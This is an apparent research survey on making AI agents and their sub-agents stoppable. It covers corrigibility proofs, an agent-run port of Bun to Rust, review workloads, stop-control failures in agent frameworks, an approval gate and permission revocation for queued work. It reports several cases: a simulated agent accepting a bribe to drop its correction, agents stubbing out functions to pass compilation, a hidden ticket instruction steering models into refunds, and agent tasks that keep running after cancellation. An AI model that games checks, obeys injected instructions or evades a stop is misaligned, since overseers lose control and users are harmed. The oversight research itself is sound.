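Holtman's proof covers how the agent responds to its own button, but assumes that the agent will have an incentive to keep control of its sub-agents. The proof also requires that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its goal intact, and that neither its rewards nor the outside world depends on which goal it currently has. One simulation broke the first of these conditions by offering the agent free petrol cars if it removed the correction from its own goal, and the agent refused four cars but accepted six.

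A penalty of 10,000 points for changing the agent's goal raised the bribe to about 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that large penalties have side effects. The agent might devote extensive resources to protecting its goal from meteorites, or pay off anyone who threatened to alter it, even if the threat was hardly credible. Hudson's penalty for uncorrectable descendants seems less likely to have these effects, because it applies only to what the agent itself does.

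Holtman also suggests that society make sure parts with built-in stop functions are always cheaper than parts without them. If agents usually build sub-agents from parts sold on the open market, they would then have no reason to choose anything else. In the earlier example, this would close the gap between 60 and 100 without changing the agent's goal. The approach depends on someone being able to regulate the sellers, and it doesn't cover sub-agents that an agent writes itself.

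### Copying the values instead

In Nayebi's design, every sub-agent that the agent spawns receives an exact copy of the agent's ranked values, so the sub-agent is corrigible by construction. The design doesn't rely on a penalty or on the agent's own interest in control.

The design greatly limits unattended work, because deference in the model means waiting for a person's approval. At each step, the agent can act at once, wait for approval, or shut itself down. The top-ranked value rewards waiting and penalises the other two choices, so the best policy is to ask before every action. Sub-agents with the same values would ask too. In the accounts job, somebody would have to approve each of the night's 400 entries and every email the sub-agent sends to a customer. Nayebi's design therefore combines inheritance with step-by-step approval, which strict inheritance doesn't require.

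The guarantee also weakens as the job gets longer. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, allowing for errors in how it learned its values. One factor in that limit grows with every round. For an agent that values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now, the factor is about 17 after ten rounds, 1,700 after fifty and 339,000 after a hundred. The real chance of failure may be far lower, but if the job has no end date, the limit eventually exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Nayebi's longer 2025 version adds that the proof applies to agents this patient only if their rewards are capped.

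### Checking software that never ends

Copying values helps only while the copies stay intact. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can alter an agent or one of its descendants, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof, given in the longer version, uses the halting problem, the established result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually finish. For any program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and misbehaves once it finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such agents were safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

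The result concerns all possible agents, so people can still check particular ones. For example, a programmer can read a short matching program and see that it makes one pass through the bank statement and stops. Nayebi lists three ways to live with the limit: allow only agents of a kind that people can fully check, accept guarantees that hold with high probability, or rely on incentives, detection and response. Nayebi doubts that developers will restrict their agents and prefers the other two. But restriction looks practical for much of what an agent leaves running, since a job like reconciliation doesn't need software that can do everything.

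Nayebi claims that if the number of steps is fixed in advance, a computer can determine in a reasonable time, with a small chance of error, whether the agent could break the rules within those steps. The owner could also prove the answer to an outsider without revealing the program or its data. Part of the claim seems too strong, because the definition of safety requires the chance of a violation to be exactly zero, and a check that samples possible runs can't establish that. An agent that misbehaves only after guessing a forty-digit number would pass almost any such test. It is safer to treat the result as a way of showing that violations are rare.

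Software with no end date has to be checked repeatedly. If the nightly run takes 1,000 steps and a check covers 30,000, the finance department needs a new check every thirty nights. Each check applies to the program and its surroundings together, so somebody should repeat it early if the bank changes its file format before then. Nayebi may have periods much shorter than thirty nights in mind. The 2025 version mentions tests of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and says that agents working for several hours will need better data for measuring honesty and side effects.

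The company could make the program's permission to run depend on the check. Holtman describes a stop button that works this way. An operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message allowing it to continue with its normal goal, and the agent treats a missing message as a press of the button. The finance department could send the nightly job such a message after each successful check. If the messages stopped, the job would stop too, even if everyone had forgotten it existed.

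Strict inheritance can make a program stoppable without these predictions. The finance department can delete the two o'clock entry and end a run in progress without knowing what the program would have done next year. It does need to know that the program can't move itself out of reach, and it can ensure this in advance by denying the program network access and any credentials beyond those for the bank data.

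## A program of half a million lines ported by agents in eleven days

Deleting one entry from a nightly schedule takes little effort, but controlling a job that keeps dozens of agents busy around the clock might take more. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, ran such a job in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to port Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. In eleven days, the agents translated 535,496 lines of code, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests.

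Sumner wanted the change because Zig programmers must release memory by hand, and their mistakes had caused a long run of leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. He thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, with no time to fix or improve anything else, so his team would never have attempted it by hand. The AI's work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

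The figure of a year is a guess, and Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But the new version is certainly in use. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files. Anthropic also reports similar projects, in which individual developers there ported ten code packages in a month, ranging from tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

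### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read the results and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

He then ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that hands out tasks to many copies of Claude. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. For every file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The two reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

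The agents worked through the night. Sumner's log for 6 May lists 944 saved changes between midnight and 5 a.m., and 695 in the busiest hour later that morning. He monitored the workflows for most of the eleven days, reading their output for signs of trouble. He doesn't say how much of the work ran while he was asleep, so the port is good evidence about one person supervising many agents, but less so about work that nobody watches.

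Nobody could have read the million new lines carefully in that time. Sumner relied instead on the reviewing agents, the Rust compiler and Bun's existing tests. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. The tests are written in a third language, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, compared much of the old and new code himself, and merged the port into Bun's main code.

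These checks missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it) and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A rule requiring a person to approve each agent before it started would not have caught this, because the fault appeared only in the code the agent wrote.

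### Where the engineer stepped in

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to interfere with each other. One ran a command that set aside unfinished changes in their shared copy of the code, another restored changes, and a later command discarded them. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid such commands, and the work resumed. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours. Both times, he changed the instructions and left the code to the agents.

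Instructions didn't solve every problem. Some of Bun's tests deliberately strain the computer, for example by starting about 10,000 processes or writing gigabytes of data to disk. Sumner put the test runs into groups that the operating system could isolate, with limits on memory and computing time. This grouping also makes the runs easier to stop, because one command can end everything in a group, including processes that nobody has listed.

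The machine running the agents ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Each crash stopped every agent at once, without warning or a chance to tidy up. The port still finished in eleven days, so an occasional deliberate stop would hardly have delayed it.

### What each version of the rule would have cost

Suppose strict inheritance had required only that Sumner be able to stop everything the agents started. The agents seem to have run on a single rented cloud machine, so switching it off would have stopped them, but not the test runs they had triggered elsewhere, each with up to 142 parts spread over six kinds of machine. A stop command would also have had to cancel those runs, which build services normally let customers do. Sumner doesn't report testing such a command. Writing one might take an afternoon, and if he had used it and lost an hour, that would have been about 0.4% of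 the eleven days.

A requirement that he could undo the agents' work would also have been easy to meet at first, because they worked on a separate branch of the code, which he could have abandoned at any time before the merge. Undoing the work became harder once Claude Code shipped with the new version, because it then meant sending every user another update.

If a person had to approve everything the agents started, the time needed for approvals would have depended on what counted as a start. The figures in the table are illustrative, based on the assumptions that each decision takes one minute and that a new agent was started for each of the four roles on each file.

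| What a person must approve | Decisions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance, but a stop command reaches everything | 0 | None, apart from building the command |
| Each workflow | About 50 | 50 minutes |
| Each agent used to translate the files | 5,792 | 97 hours |
| Each process in one run of a test that starts 10,000 | 10,000 | 167 hours |

Approving the workflows would have added almost no work, since Sumner was already planning and adjusting them. Approving each translating agent would have taken one person twelve eight-hour days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, after which the agents still had to fix compiler errors and failing tests. Approving each process would have taken someone a month of working time for one run of one test. Sumner could not have run the project as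 he did under either of the last two rules.

Requiring approval for each agent would also have discouraged checking. Three of the four agents assigned to a file were there to find or correct the first agent's mistakes. An engineer short of time could have cut the time spent on approvals from 97 hours to 24 by dropping all three, and the code would have been worse.

### The same sum for a whole company

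Anthropic runs agents on a much larger scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each agent started one new process an hour and a person spent one minute reviewing it. Each hour would then produce 30,000 minutes of review, enough to occupy 500 people working without a break. Covering nights and weekends with staff on forty-hour weeks would take 2,100 people.

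The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how often agents need review. If each agent started one process a day, 21 reviewers on duty would be enough. If a person had to approve every action, the number would be far higher than 500. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports more than a billion agent decisions in August. Reviewing each for one minute would require over 22,000 people on duty day and night.

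Anthropic gives almost all of this work to software. A monitoring program screens every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks records of past actions and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. If each took an hour to read, one full-time employee could nearly keep up. A company can therefore run 30,000 agents with very little human reading, but these figures don't show whether that is safe, because they don't include the number of serious problems in the records that no person read.

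### What happens when reviewers can't keep up

The best evidence on the limits of human attention comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an ordinary software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally wait for a colleague's review. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

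Output per developer eventually doubled, but He and colleagues attribute only a rise of about 46% to AI use in their preferred estimate. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
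| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviewers mostly dealt with the extra load by approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Late in the study, the company also began letting some changes through with only automated approval. Requiring a human decision for every process would probably lead to the same rubber-stamping.

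The study is less clear about whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did quick follow-up fixes. He and colleagues point out that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied a single company that had eagerly adopted AI and put no limit on spending. The evidence on background work is indirect, because reviewers were judging finished code, not deciding whether a process could start. The study also doesn't examine stop controls or separate code that AI wrote overnight from code written with a developer watching.

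*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a November 2026 survey of developers, also describes more pull requests than people can review. Its example of a company that ordered a doubling of output closely resembles the one He and colleagues studied, so it may not be a separate case. The survey also includes an extreme case, the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Even that instruction is compatible with strict inheritance, because a company can stop a program that none of its employees has read.

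OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that work for longer without supervision. It reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Nobody can closely watch three agents and also do a job. Still, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

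That figure doesn't show that half the tasks would have failed without help, although OpenAI does say that agents still need considerable steering. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and how long each would have taken a person, so an agent may finish a "six-hour" task much sooner. The figure also doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from an hour of repairs. Still, it suggests that developers have their own reasons to want agents they can interrupt and redirect. It also means that some jobs would go badly overnight whatever the safety rules, because nobody would be awake to help.

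### The rival without the rule

We can now put numbers on the commercial worry about strict inheritance. Suppose two companies want to port a program like Bun, and only one requires a person to approve every agent. The company without that rule finishes in eleven days. The other spends longer than that approving the translation alone, or gives up and keeps the old program with its crashes.

The gap could also widen with time. He and colleagues found that developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months of using AI and twice as much after nine. Some of that may be because busier developers use AI more, but if practice does help, a company that holds its agents back also learns more slowly how to use them. Each employee also has more to approve as they direct more work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future sketched by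 Anthropic in which people still set the direction of research, but a company of 100 does the work of 100,000. In an eight-hour day, each employee would then have about 29 seconds for each day's worth of work a person once did. A company that insisted on approving the details would lose its customers to one that didn't, and its rule would then no longer protect anyone.

This seems a convincing argument against requiring a human decision for each agent or process. Hiring more reviewers would help, but the rival could spend the same money on more agents. Letting other agents approve them would be faster, but then no person would be making the decision, and the approving agents would be more descendants that somebody has to be able to stop.

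Competition gives companies almost no reason to leave out a stop command. A rival that did the Bun port without one would have saved perhaps an afternoon, and its engineer would have had a harder time when the agents started discarding each other's work. Approving the 50 workflows would have taken less than an hour, a delay no customer would notice. Competition doesn't rule out much longer interruptions either. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, longer than the entire port took.

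A rival without a stop rule could gain a real advantage over a company with one if useful work depended on services that the company could not stop, such as the supplier's credit-note system in the accounts job. Sumner's agents had little need for such services because they were translating his own team's code on a machine that the team could switch off.

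## Six agent frameworks whose stop controls were tested

Sumner could stop his agents by switching off one machine. Most developers rely on the stop controls of an agent framework, a software library that passes requests between a language model and the tools it uses. A single-author preprint from July 2026 reports tests of those controls in six widely used open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. In all six, an action could still take effect after someone cancelled the run that started it.

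The basic tests used a fixed script in place of a language model, so they measure only the framework, not whether a model would stop when told to.

### Four expectations and how they failed

A protected effect is a change in the outside world, such as a payment or a sent email, that needs permission at the moment it happens. Somebody who uses the pause, reject and cancel controls would probably expect four things:

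1. No protected effect happens while the run waits for approval.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. Resuming a run doesn't repeat what it has already done.
4. Nothing more happens once somebody cancels the run or it times out.

Suppose the accounts agent proposes two actions at once, writing off a $900 debt and emailing the customer to say so. The developer has put an approval step on the write-off only. The framework runs the actions on parallel branches, so the email goes out while the write-off waits for the clerk. By the time the clerk says no, the customer has read that the debt is gone. This breaks the first two expectations. The same failure occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no pause of this kind to test.

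LangGraph and LangGraph.js can repeat an action if a single step of the job posts one entry in the books and then asks the clerk to approve another. When the clerk approves, both frameworks run the step again from the beginning and post the first entry a second time. LangGraph's documentation warns that a resumed step starts over, but developers have to plan for it themselves. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid the problem by keeping a record of completed work.

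The cancellation failure leaves a true orphan, a tool that keeps running after the agent's run is cancelled. The agent calls a slow mail tool, the finance department cancels the run, and the framework reports that the run has ended, but the email still goes out a few seconds later. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that cancelling the main program doesn't interrupt. Tools that give up control whenever they wait for something stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where they were tested, but carried on in JavaScript. Two tools that do the same job can therefore respond differently to the same cancel button, and the person pressing it has no way to know which kind is running.

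An action that takes effect after a timeout can also mislead the agent. If a payment upload to the bank has a 30-second limit but takes 40 seconds, the run reports a failure at 30 seconds and the payment goes through at 40. An agent that retries in between could pay twice.

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
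|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval step | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | Timeout reported only after the action |

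The frameworks differ most in the timeout column. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so the author set an ordinary deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI has a limit, but it reported the timeout only after the work had finished and taken effect. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least avoids giving developers false assurance.

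### When the parallel action gets through

LangGraph works in rounds. All the steps that are ready run at the same time, and the next round begins when they have all finished. The author generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval point and one to three actions, and recorded which actions went ahead while the workflow was paused for approval.

| Position of the action | Went ahead during the pause |
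|---|---|
| Same round as the approval point, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
| A later round, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval point | 0 of 363 |

The pause therefore predictably blocks the next round and everything that depends on the approval, but lets the current round finish. A faster clerk wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it.

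The bottom row of the table also limits what the headline result means. In the sweep, all 363 actions behind the approval point waited for approval, and the actions that went ahead were others running alongside them. The preprint nevertheless presents the failure as a breach of the expectation that an action with an approval step will wait for approval. A developer could probably avoid much of the trouble by putting an approval step on every consequential action, although LangGraph users have reported bugs when several approvals are pending at once.

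The author then tested real models on three tasks known to provoke the failure, with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. In 300 runs per model, the action went ahead during the pause 133 times with GPT-4o, 56 times with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and never with a DeepSeek model, for a total of 215 in 1,200 runs. GPT-4o's results were similar on LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js, so the failure isn't limited to one framework.

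Whenever a model proposed the consequential action alongside another one, the action went through. The author acknowledges that the sweep would predict this, given how the branches were wired. The useful measurement is how often models propose such combinations on realistic work. To find out, the author recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that other researchers wrote. Of 431 turns in which a model used tools, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o proposed two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns that included one, while Claude never did. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time, so they rarely triggered the failure that the frameworks allowed.

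That is only a tendency of the models, and it doesn't hold for some kinds of work. On five tasks that each called for two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also override the tendency. When a customer's support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside other calls in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. The sub-agent in the accounts job reads emails that any customer can write, so the reassuring τ-bench result may not apply to it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may well behave differently.

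None of the live runs measured how often a cancelled run leaves something behind. Leaving something behind is the more important failure for strict inheritance, which concerns stopping rather than approval. The author searched public bug trackers and found thirteen reports of failures like these: six of repeated actions, five of confusion between parallel approvals and two of runs that continued after cancellation. These reports can show that the failures occur outside a laboratory, but not how common they are.

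### Tasks that check in

Temporal, a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes, was put through the same kinds of test. It records each completed step, so a restarted job doesn't repeat it. But it let a parallel action go ahead during an approval pause and late work take effect after a timeout, though its documentation never claims that it prevents either.

Temporal delivers a cancel request to a running task only through heartbeats, the regular signals a task sends to show that it is still working. In testing, a task that sent no heartbeats still took effect after it was cancelled, while the same task with heartbeats received the request and did nothing further.

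Suppose the accounts agent starts a task that emails 200 customers. If the task checks for a cancel request before each email, the finance department can stop it with at most one more message going out. If it checks only at the start, all 200 may go out. Checking before each email takes a line or two of code inside a loop and adds a delay too short for any customer to notice. Most of the cancellation problems in the table seem to come from tools that never check for a cancel request.

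This arrangement works only if whoever writes each task includes the check. It suits programs a company writes itself but is weaker for code an agent writes at night, unless the agent must use a template that includes the check.

### Later versions and other software

Nobody appears to have repeated the tests independently, and later evidence doesn't suggest a general fix. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) lists the stop controls of several frameworks, based on official documentation and released code. In a LangGraph version later than the one tested, cancelling a run stops its worker, but a tool call may already have started. In the OpenAI framework, tools that can't be interrupted still run to the end. CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and number of steps. Zhan and colleagues didn't rerun the July tests, so some of the failures may no longer occur.

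The survey also covers software outside the original six. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep running after someone cancels their group. Something similar happens with the accounts agent's two sub-agents.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out a checklist for the program that surrounds a language model and applies it to Crewroom, the author's own product. Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items, failed 14 and was not tested on five. It failed the item requiring a stop to hold everywhere. It had passed a test of that item's core rule, that no new tool call or model request may begin after a stop, so the fault lay in another part of the item. This is limited evidence because one developer assessed one product, but developers have little reason to mark down their own work.

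Some frameworks do let the developer choose when a cancellation takes effect. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to the Eino framework, describes three settings: cancel immediately, after the model's current reply, or after the current tool calls finish. If the chosen moment doesn't arrive in time, Eino cancels immediately and reports that it did. The third setting would give the accounts job time to finish a double entry. An immediate cancel presumably still can't recall an email that a tool is already sending.

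### A gate outside the framework

The preprint's own repair leaves the frameworks as they are and puts a separate program, SoundGate, between the tools and the outside world. Before a tool does anything consequential, it sends the gate a request with the name of the run and a label for the action, such as "reminder for invoice 1042". The gate applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
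2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if the gate releases the request. An orphan on a worker thread can go on computing after a cancellation, but the first rule stops it from sending its email. If LangGraph runs a step twice, the second rule blocks the repeat, provided the label stays the same. If the tool generated a new label on each attempt, the gate wouldn't detect the repeat. If two different reminders shared a label, the gate would block the second.

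This makes it more useful to define stopping a descendant as reaching quiescence than as ending its process. Quiescence is the state in which no further protected effect can occur under a withdrawn permission, even if some processes still run. A forgotten program that can only waste electricity is a nuisance, but shutting it down isn't urgent.

The gate can enforce inheritance only if the run name covers an agent's descendants. If the sub-agent that emails customers started a new run under its own name, cancelling the first agent's run would not stop the emails. A company would have to make every sub-agent use its parent's run name, or keep a record of which runs belong together and cancel them all.

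With the gate in place, none of the earlier failures recurred in any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs with real models produced no action during a pause. The paper also proves the rules correct for a simplified model of the gate and compares the real program with that model over 12 million operations. This checking exposed two bugs, one of which would have let the gate release the same action twice.

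*Cordon* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, which treats a task as a single transaction and holds back irreversible effects until it can check the whole task. That could catch emails that look reasonable individually but not together. It would also delay the first email until the check, so the design seems better suited to a nightly batch than to a conversation with a customer.

### What the gate costs

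In 20 τ-bench conversations, GPT-4o made 20 changes through the gate, with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 and added about 1 millisecond to each, in conversations that typically lasted 37 seconds. The sample is small, but the gate follows fixed rules, so it would block a legitimate change mainly because of a badly chosen label, which a larger test of the same tools might not reveal either. The agent's success differed between the runs with and without the gate in eight of the 20 conversations. The paper attributes this to randomness in the models, since the gate refused nothing and the agent did better with it in three of the eight.

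The gate can save each decision to disk before it responds, so that the decisions survive a crash. In that mode, a request took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, and one workstation handled about 12,000 requests a second when many programs sent them at once. Anthropic reported about a billion agent decisions for August, which averages about 370 a second, and most of those were probably not protected effects. For the accounts job, 400 entries at 10 milliseconds each would add four seconds to the night's work, while a clerk would need at least two hours to approve them.

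An outage of the gate also halts the job, because tools that can't reach it must refuse to act. In a version with three copies of the gate, when one crashed, another took over within two seconds. Keeping the copies far apart slows each request, but still by only tens of milliseconds.

### No way around the gate

All these results depend on every protected effect passing through the gate. A single tool that sends email directly would bypass the gate, which would have no record of the email. Connecting a tool to the gate takes about 22 lines of Python, but somebody has to find every tool that needs connecting. The preprint describes this search as the real work of adopting the gate, but gives no figure for how much work it takes in a large working system.

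A company can enforce the gate without relying on programmers to remember every tool. The author used Linux features to confine tools so that the gate was the only network address they could reach, and ran the five Python frameworks that way. If a programmer forgets to route a tool through the gate, the tool fails with an error on its first attempt, and somebody fixes it. Without the confinement, it would have sent the email unnoticed. Shared files and memory need separate restrictions, because one program can leave a file that another, unconfined program acts on.

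The confinement creates a practical problem that didn't arise in the experiments, which used only harmless local actions. A tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the mail server, even after the gate has released its email. A trusted program outside the confined area has to send the email. That program would be a sensible place to keep the mail password, out of the agents' reach.

Nor can the gate recall anything it has already released, including work that is now waiting in an outside provider's queue.

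A company that wants strict inheritance can't rely on the cancel button in the tested versions of these frameworks. It has to add the missing control itself, and most of the expense is the time engineers spend finding every route by which its agents can act. After that, its nightly reconciliation finishes about four seconds later than the same job at a competitor with no gate.

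## Scheduled jobs and queued work that outlive the agent

A gate such as SoundGate can block an action only before releasing it, but background work often passes its last permission check hours before it runs. The work then waits in a scheduler's list, a message queue or another department's system, all of which can run without the agent. How burdensome strict inheritance is depends heavily on whether a company can stop such work without stopping much else.

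Even a program on the agent's own computer can outlast a stop command. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports five tests of the stop controls in each of three coding agents. Claude Code reported a background task as stopped and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task. Gemini CLI listed background processes but had no tool for stopping them. In all 45 runs of a related test, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could, so a sub-agent that outlives its parent could probably do as much damage as the parent.

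### A refund already in the queue

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case where every check correctly shows that an agent has stopped, but the work it started still goes ahead. In the accounts job, for example, the agent might decide to refund a customer $900 and send the instruction to a payments worker, a program that takes messages from a queue and makes the payments one by one. The bank sets the money aside. A clerk then cancels the agent's task and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's access token, and confirms that the agent's process has ended. Ten minutes later, the worker reaches the message and pays the $900.

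None of the clerk's three steps affected the queued message. The queue checked the agent's permission when it accepted the instruction, and the worker pays with its own credentials, so nobody checks again whether the refund should go ahead. The clerk revoked a token that the refund no longer needed. Full revocation would withdraw the permission so that nothing could still act on it.

An obvious fix is to pass the stop command to everything downstream of the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as a risk sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor has gone, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, builds this in. Revoking a parent agent's credential immediately invalidates the credentials of all its sub-agents and of any sub-agents they have created.

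That works well if every sub-agent has a single parent. But suppose the purchasing department pays its suppliers through the same payments worker. Killing the worker because finance stopped one agent would also halt purchasing's payments. This is over-revocation, which takes away permission that somebody else validly gave. Leaving the worker running would be under-revocation, because it would still pay the refund.

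The solution is to stop the work without shutting down the worker that runs it. A root is the person or account whose permission a chain of delegated work depends on. Here finance and purchasing are separate roots, and each payment in the queue depends on one of them. Under strict inheritance, finance therefore needs to be able to stop anything the machines do on its permission, but it doesn't need the power to shut down every machine its agent uses.

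### Withdrawing one permission

Zhu and Wang's goal is quiescence for one root at a time, which they call root-scoped quiescence. Their procedure has five parts:

1. Retire the permission. A permanent record marks finance's current permission as withdrawn.
2. Block new grants. From the same moment, nobody can issue, pass on or widen a permission that rests on the withdrawn one.
3. Put up barriers. Each service that accepts protected effects, such as the payment system or the mail server, starts refusing requests that rest on the withdrawn permission.
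4. Account for work in transit. Every message that had left one system before the withdrawal must have a known outcome.
5. Separate the shared work. A job may continue only if it switches to another current permission that is sufficient without the withdrawn one.

The barriers can't all go up at the moment of withdrawal, because notice takes time to reach each system. If the refund reaches the payment system after the withdrawal but before the barrier is up, it goes through. Once the barrier is up, the payment system must produce a receipt for each such payment, so finance learns exactly which ones went through. Any request that arrives after that fails, even if the worker accepted the message days earlier.

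Work in transit must be tracked separately because accurate reports from each system can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the agent's outgoing mailbox reports that it is empty just before a message enters it, and the payments queue reports that it is empty just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, yet a refund is on its way. Zhu and Wang give every handover a unique label and fix the list of labels at the moment of withdrawal. Each listed handover must be accepted by a known recipient, be refused at a barrier, or expire under an enforced deadline. Counting the messages wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

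The last part prevents the worker from using its other duties to justify the refund. The worker may still act for purchasing, but that doesn't entitle it to make a payment that only finance approved. If both departments had independently approved the same payment, the worker could proceed under purchasing's permission instead, for the same amount and purpose. If company policy required approval from both, purchasing's approval alone wouldn't be enough and the payment would have to stop.

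### Why a timeout is not a success

After a withdrawal, the procedure returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence that every barrier is up, every message has an outcome, and any continuing work has a separate permission. "Not quiescent" means the evidence shows something still live, such as an unaccounted-for refund. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the payment system hasn't replied. If any work is known to be live, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if other evidence is missing or contradictory.

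Waiting alone never turns either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". A payment system that accepted the refund and then lost its connection looks the same from outside as one that never received it, even after an hour of silence. A single endpoint whose state can't be checked can keep the verdict indeterminate forever. Time counts as evidence only when the service itself enforces a deadline. If the payment system reliably refuses messages more than an hour old, an hour's wait rules out a late payment.

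Even after a "quiescent" verdict, payments that went through before the barrier remain paid, and recovering the money is a separate job that needs its own permission. Purchasing's work may still be running, and finance's month-end reconciliation may be half done.

The verdict also covers only the services and routes that the company has registered. If the agent found a way to send email through an unregistered account, the emails could continue after a "quiescent" verdict. As with the gate, somebody has to find every such route before the verdict can cover it.

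Zhu and Wang ran 17 small test cases, and all gave the outcome they had specified. The most informative ones compared what happened to an effect that a worker had already scheduled.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also retired the permission, with no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the permission and put up a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

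In two more cases, the barrier held after a restart and against a process that had started before the withdrawal. The two cases with missing evidence gave indeterminate results. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

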